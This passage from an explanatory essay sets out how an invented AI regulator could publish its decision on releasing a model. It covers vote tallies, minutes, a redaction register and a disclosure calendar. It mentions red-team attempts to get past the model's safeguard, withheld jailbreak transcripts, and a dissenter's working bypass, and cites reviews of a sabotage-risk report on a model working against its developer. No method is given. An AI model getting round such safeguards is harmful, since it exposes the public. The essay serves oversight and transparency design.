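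But seven votes on a three-step scale make a crude measure. The average can change only in steps of 1/7, or 0.14, and a single vote can reverse the sign of the gap. If one member of the majority had chosen delay, the average would have risen only to 1.57, but the decision would have become a delay, which scores 2, and the gap would have been −0.43. The average is also ambiguous. Two votes for release and five for delay also produce 1.43, on a panel that is much more divided and has reached the opposite result. Readers therefore need the number of votes for each option as well as the average.

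The scores are arbitrary too. If a delay counted as 3 instead of 2, on the grounds that it costs a company far more than limits do, the same votes would give a gap of 0.86. An eight-week delay also scores the same as a two-year delay.

A wide gap need not mean that the evidence was unusually uncertain, either. Firrell and Reinold (2021), two Bank of England economists, also coded votes on a three-step scale and averaged them. They found that dissent on the MPC was no more common in uncertain periods. Members' opinions changed more over time in those periods but did not spread further apart. In their working paper, *Uncertainty and voting on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, they call it "unreliable" to treat the voting record as reflecting uncertainty. In this example, the three dissenters were as sure of the test results as the majority was.

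### The minutes, two weeks later

The Authority publishes its minutes on 28 March, after its redaction official has ruled on the proposed cuts. This extract covers the end of the meeting:

> 6\. Members considered two explanations for the 40 clean results. The safeguard might be strong, or all four testers might have missed the same weakness. Staff thought the first more likely but had no evidence against the second.
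>
> 7\. *Concern 4: that the company had set the amount of testing.* Staff confirmed that Ostrel's timetable had left time for only 40 of the 100 long attempts that staff had planned. In future the Authority will fix the number of attempts before testing starts, and will not decide until the testers have finished.
>
> 8\. *Concern 9: that a customer's employee could misuse an account with a checked identity.* Staff replied that Ostrel's logs would identify the account afterwards but might not identify the person. The concern remains open.
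>
> 9\. Members wrote down their votes before hearing anyone else's. The chair put to the vote a proposal to allow the release with limits. Four members voted for it. Three voted against, preferring an eight-week delay.

The new rule in paragraph 7 came out of an argument about one model but affects every later applicant. Paragraph 8 would matter most after a disaster, because it records that the Authority approved the model with the concern unanswered.

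### The register of the file

A register published with the minutes lists the main items in the file and what the Authority did with each.

| Item in the file | Treatment | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result: 391 of 400 attempts stopped | Publish as a range | "The safeguard stopped between 95% and 99% of 400 attempts." |
| Number of testers | Publish | "Eleven testers took part. Four of them made all the long attempts." |
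| Result of the long attempts | Publish | "None of the 40 long attempts succeeded." |
| A type of request that the safeguard handles badly | Withhold until Ostrel repairs it | "Withheld: one paragraph on attempts that succeeded. Ground: danger to the public. Review date: 12 June 2028." |
| Conversations in which testers got past the safeguard | Cleared reviewer only | "Withheld: about 60 pages of test conversations. Ground: danger to the public. Review date: 14 March 2029. The cleared reviewer has them." |
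| Ostrel's planned launch date | Withhold until Ostrel announces it, but publish its effect | "The company's timetable left time for 40 of the 100 long attempts that staff had planned." |
| How Ostrel trained the safeguard | Withhold for a year | "Withheld: two pages on training. Ground: trade secret. Neither side relied on them. Release date: 14 March 2029." |
| The staff objection | Publish without the name | "A member of the testing staff wrote that 40 attempts could not show that the safeguard meets the standard." |

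If the Authority had written "nine test conversations" in its entry on them, readers could have subtracted nine from 400 and worked out the exact score that the range was meant to hide. The note on the weakness discloses less than it seems to, because a range that stops at 99% already shows that some attempts succeeded.

Ostrel may want the launch date left out. Its rivals could use the date, so a short delay in publishing it is fair. But the date's effect on testing is only embarrassing to Ostrel, and the minority relied on that effect, so it should not be withheld.

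In the minutes of its February 2026 committee meeting, Europe's medicines regulator says it cannot release some of the documents mentioned because the procedures are unfinished, and that they will become public once there is a final decision (EMA, 2026). The Authority goes further and puts a date on every note that begins "Withheld".

### The calendar

| When | What comes out |
|---|---|
| Same day, 14 March 2028 | Statement, vote count, both sides' reasons |
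| Two weeks | Minutes, list of concerns, register |
| 30 days | The cleared reviewer's verdict on the redactions |
| 60 days | A hearing before legislators |
| Six months | Scores for the forecasts and the results of the 60 new attempts |
| One year | The reviewer's verdict on the whole decision |
| Two years | Members' names beside their votes |
| Eight years | Transcript of the decision day |

The reviewer reports first on the redactions, which she can judge at once, and later on the decision, which she cannot judge until people have used the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example to follow for the first report. It covers five passages that Anthropic cut from a report on whether one of its models might work against it. METR asked how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests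 fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed. METR broadly accepted all five cuts, but found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It also wanted a fuller label on another, and thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

At six months the Authority scores the forecasts. Suppose that one of the 60 new attempts succeeded, which just satisfies the standard, and that Ostrel reported one breach by a customer in July. On the Brier measure, where lower is better, the majority scores 0.01 for the first forecast and 0.49 for the second, averaging 0.25. The minority scores 0.12 and 0.09, averaging about 0.11. The test came out as the majority expected, but the minority forecast better overall because it had taken borrowed accounts more seriously. Two forecasts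 are very little evidence of anyone's skill, but legislators can see from them which limit to ask about.

The reviewer who gives the one-year verdict must be able to accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR did this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agreeing that the risk was very low but judging the published evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the most reassuring answer available was "<50% chance". In the invented case, a reviewer might find that the release did little harm but that the Authority should never have based its decision on 40 attempts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not. Neither Ostrel nor the Authority should be able to veto the reviewer's report.

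The body publishes the transcript last, after eight years, as the Bank of England does. A law protects the transcript from lawsuits until then.

### Changing one fact at a time

**The minority's reason is hazardous.** One dissenter has found a way round the safeguard, and explaining her objection would teach others how to do it. The NSABB's minority faced a similar problem in 2012. It wrote that Fouchier's paper contained information that would enable misuse in the near term, and the majority wrote that the paper did not appear to. Readers could see that the two sides disagreed about a fact, but could not tell who was right.

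The Authority's calendar fails at the same point. The Authority can still publish that a member believes she has a working method and would have waited for a repair, but if the model is on sale, publishing this will prompt attackers to look for the method. The Authority should therefore require the repair before release, and it is hard to imagine four members refusing if the method works. If they doubt that it works, the cleared reviewer should have the test repeated before launch instead of waiting for her 30-day report.

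**The company claims that everything is a trade secret.** Ostrel marks all 900 pages of its file confidential. California's safety law, SB 53, leaves room for such claims. Martinez (2025) argues that the law leaves developers unsure which justifications are good enough and how much they may redact, and that some may invoke confidentiality agreements with third parties. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) found that, before the law took effect, companies were asking how to protect trade secrets.

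The Authority's redaction rule requires each claim to cover one passage and name the harm, so Ostrel could not make a blanket claim. But it could file 900 separate claims and overwhelm the official who rules on them. The Authority could still publish its statement, which draws on its own standard, votes and tests, but the register might be months late. The Authority should pay for the outside tests itself and own the results, since testers under contract to Ostrel may have agreed not to disclose them. Ostrel would also have a weak case for secrecy if it sold the model in California, where large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

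The decision is an emergency withdrawal. Ostrel 5 has been on sale for a month when someone publishes a working method of bypassing the safeguard. The Authority has only hours to act, so staff can't prepare papers, and perhaps only four members can join a call. A full statement published that day would be guesswork.

The body should announce at once that it has suspended access, on what ground, and on what date within the next week all seven members will vote on whether to continue. It should publish its reasons and any dissents with that vote, and issue another statement when it ends a suspension. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. Customers who lose a tool for 19 days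 will want to know what changed, and so will anyone who thought the suspension was right.

Withdrawal works only for a model that runs on the company's computers. If Ostrel had offered the model for download, the Authority could tell people to stop using it but could not remove their copies.

**A member leaks the vote.** The morning after the decision, a newspaper names the three dissenters, which identifies the other four members by elimination. The two-year delay on publishing names now serves no purpose, and Ostrel knows whose votes it would need to keep next time. The leak reveals nothing new about the arguments, because both sides' reasons are already public.

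The Authority should confirm all seven names that day, since staying silent would protect nobody and leave any mistakes uncorrected. If the newspaper has only one name, the Authority should not confirm all seven, because that would expose the other six members. Someone outside the panel should investigate the leak, or the majority could use the inquiry to punish a dissenter.

Leaks about how a body reached its decision are harder to answer. For example, in a leaked letter about the bird flu meeting, Michael Osterholm, one of the NSABB's dissenters, complained that he had recommended independent experts whom nobody invited (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). In a reply that became public in May, the National Institutes of Health said that it had received no suggestions from him and that he had not commented on the draft agenda (summarised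 in CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). It also said that it could not discuss the classified briefing that he had called useless. Osterholm's letter is in the appendix to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-535*. Publishing a dated list of members' proposed speakers with the minutes would have settled the argument about invitations, but not the one about the briefing.

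The Authority refuses, and a rival launches an equivalent model from a country where the Authority has no power. Anyone with an internet connection can use the rival's model. Ostrel demands a reversal, arguing that the refusal now protects nobody.

Whether a rival's launch should change the Authority's refusal depends on which standard of risk the Authority applied, which its original statement should have specified. A standard can measure the risk that one model adds to what is already available, or the total risk if every company released something similar. Anthropic addressed total risk in the report on automated research, arguing that it would stay very low if every developer had similar models and practices, and METR agreed. Under a total-risk standard, the rival's launch changes nothing, and Ostrel has to wait. Under an added-risk standard, the case for refusing has weakened, and the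 Authority should vote again. If the Authority never said which standard it was using, it will seem to be giving in if it reverses its decision, or being stubborn if it refuses again.

Outside testers can also attack the rival's safeguard, and the Authority can compare the results with the failures it feared in Ostrel's. The comparison is imperfect because the rival's safeguard may be better or worse than Ostrel's. The Authority should publish the comparison in its next regular report, even if it suggests that Ostrel's model would have been safe.
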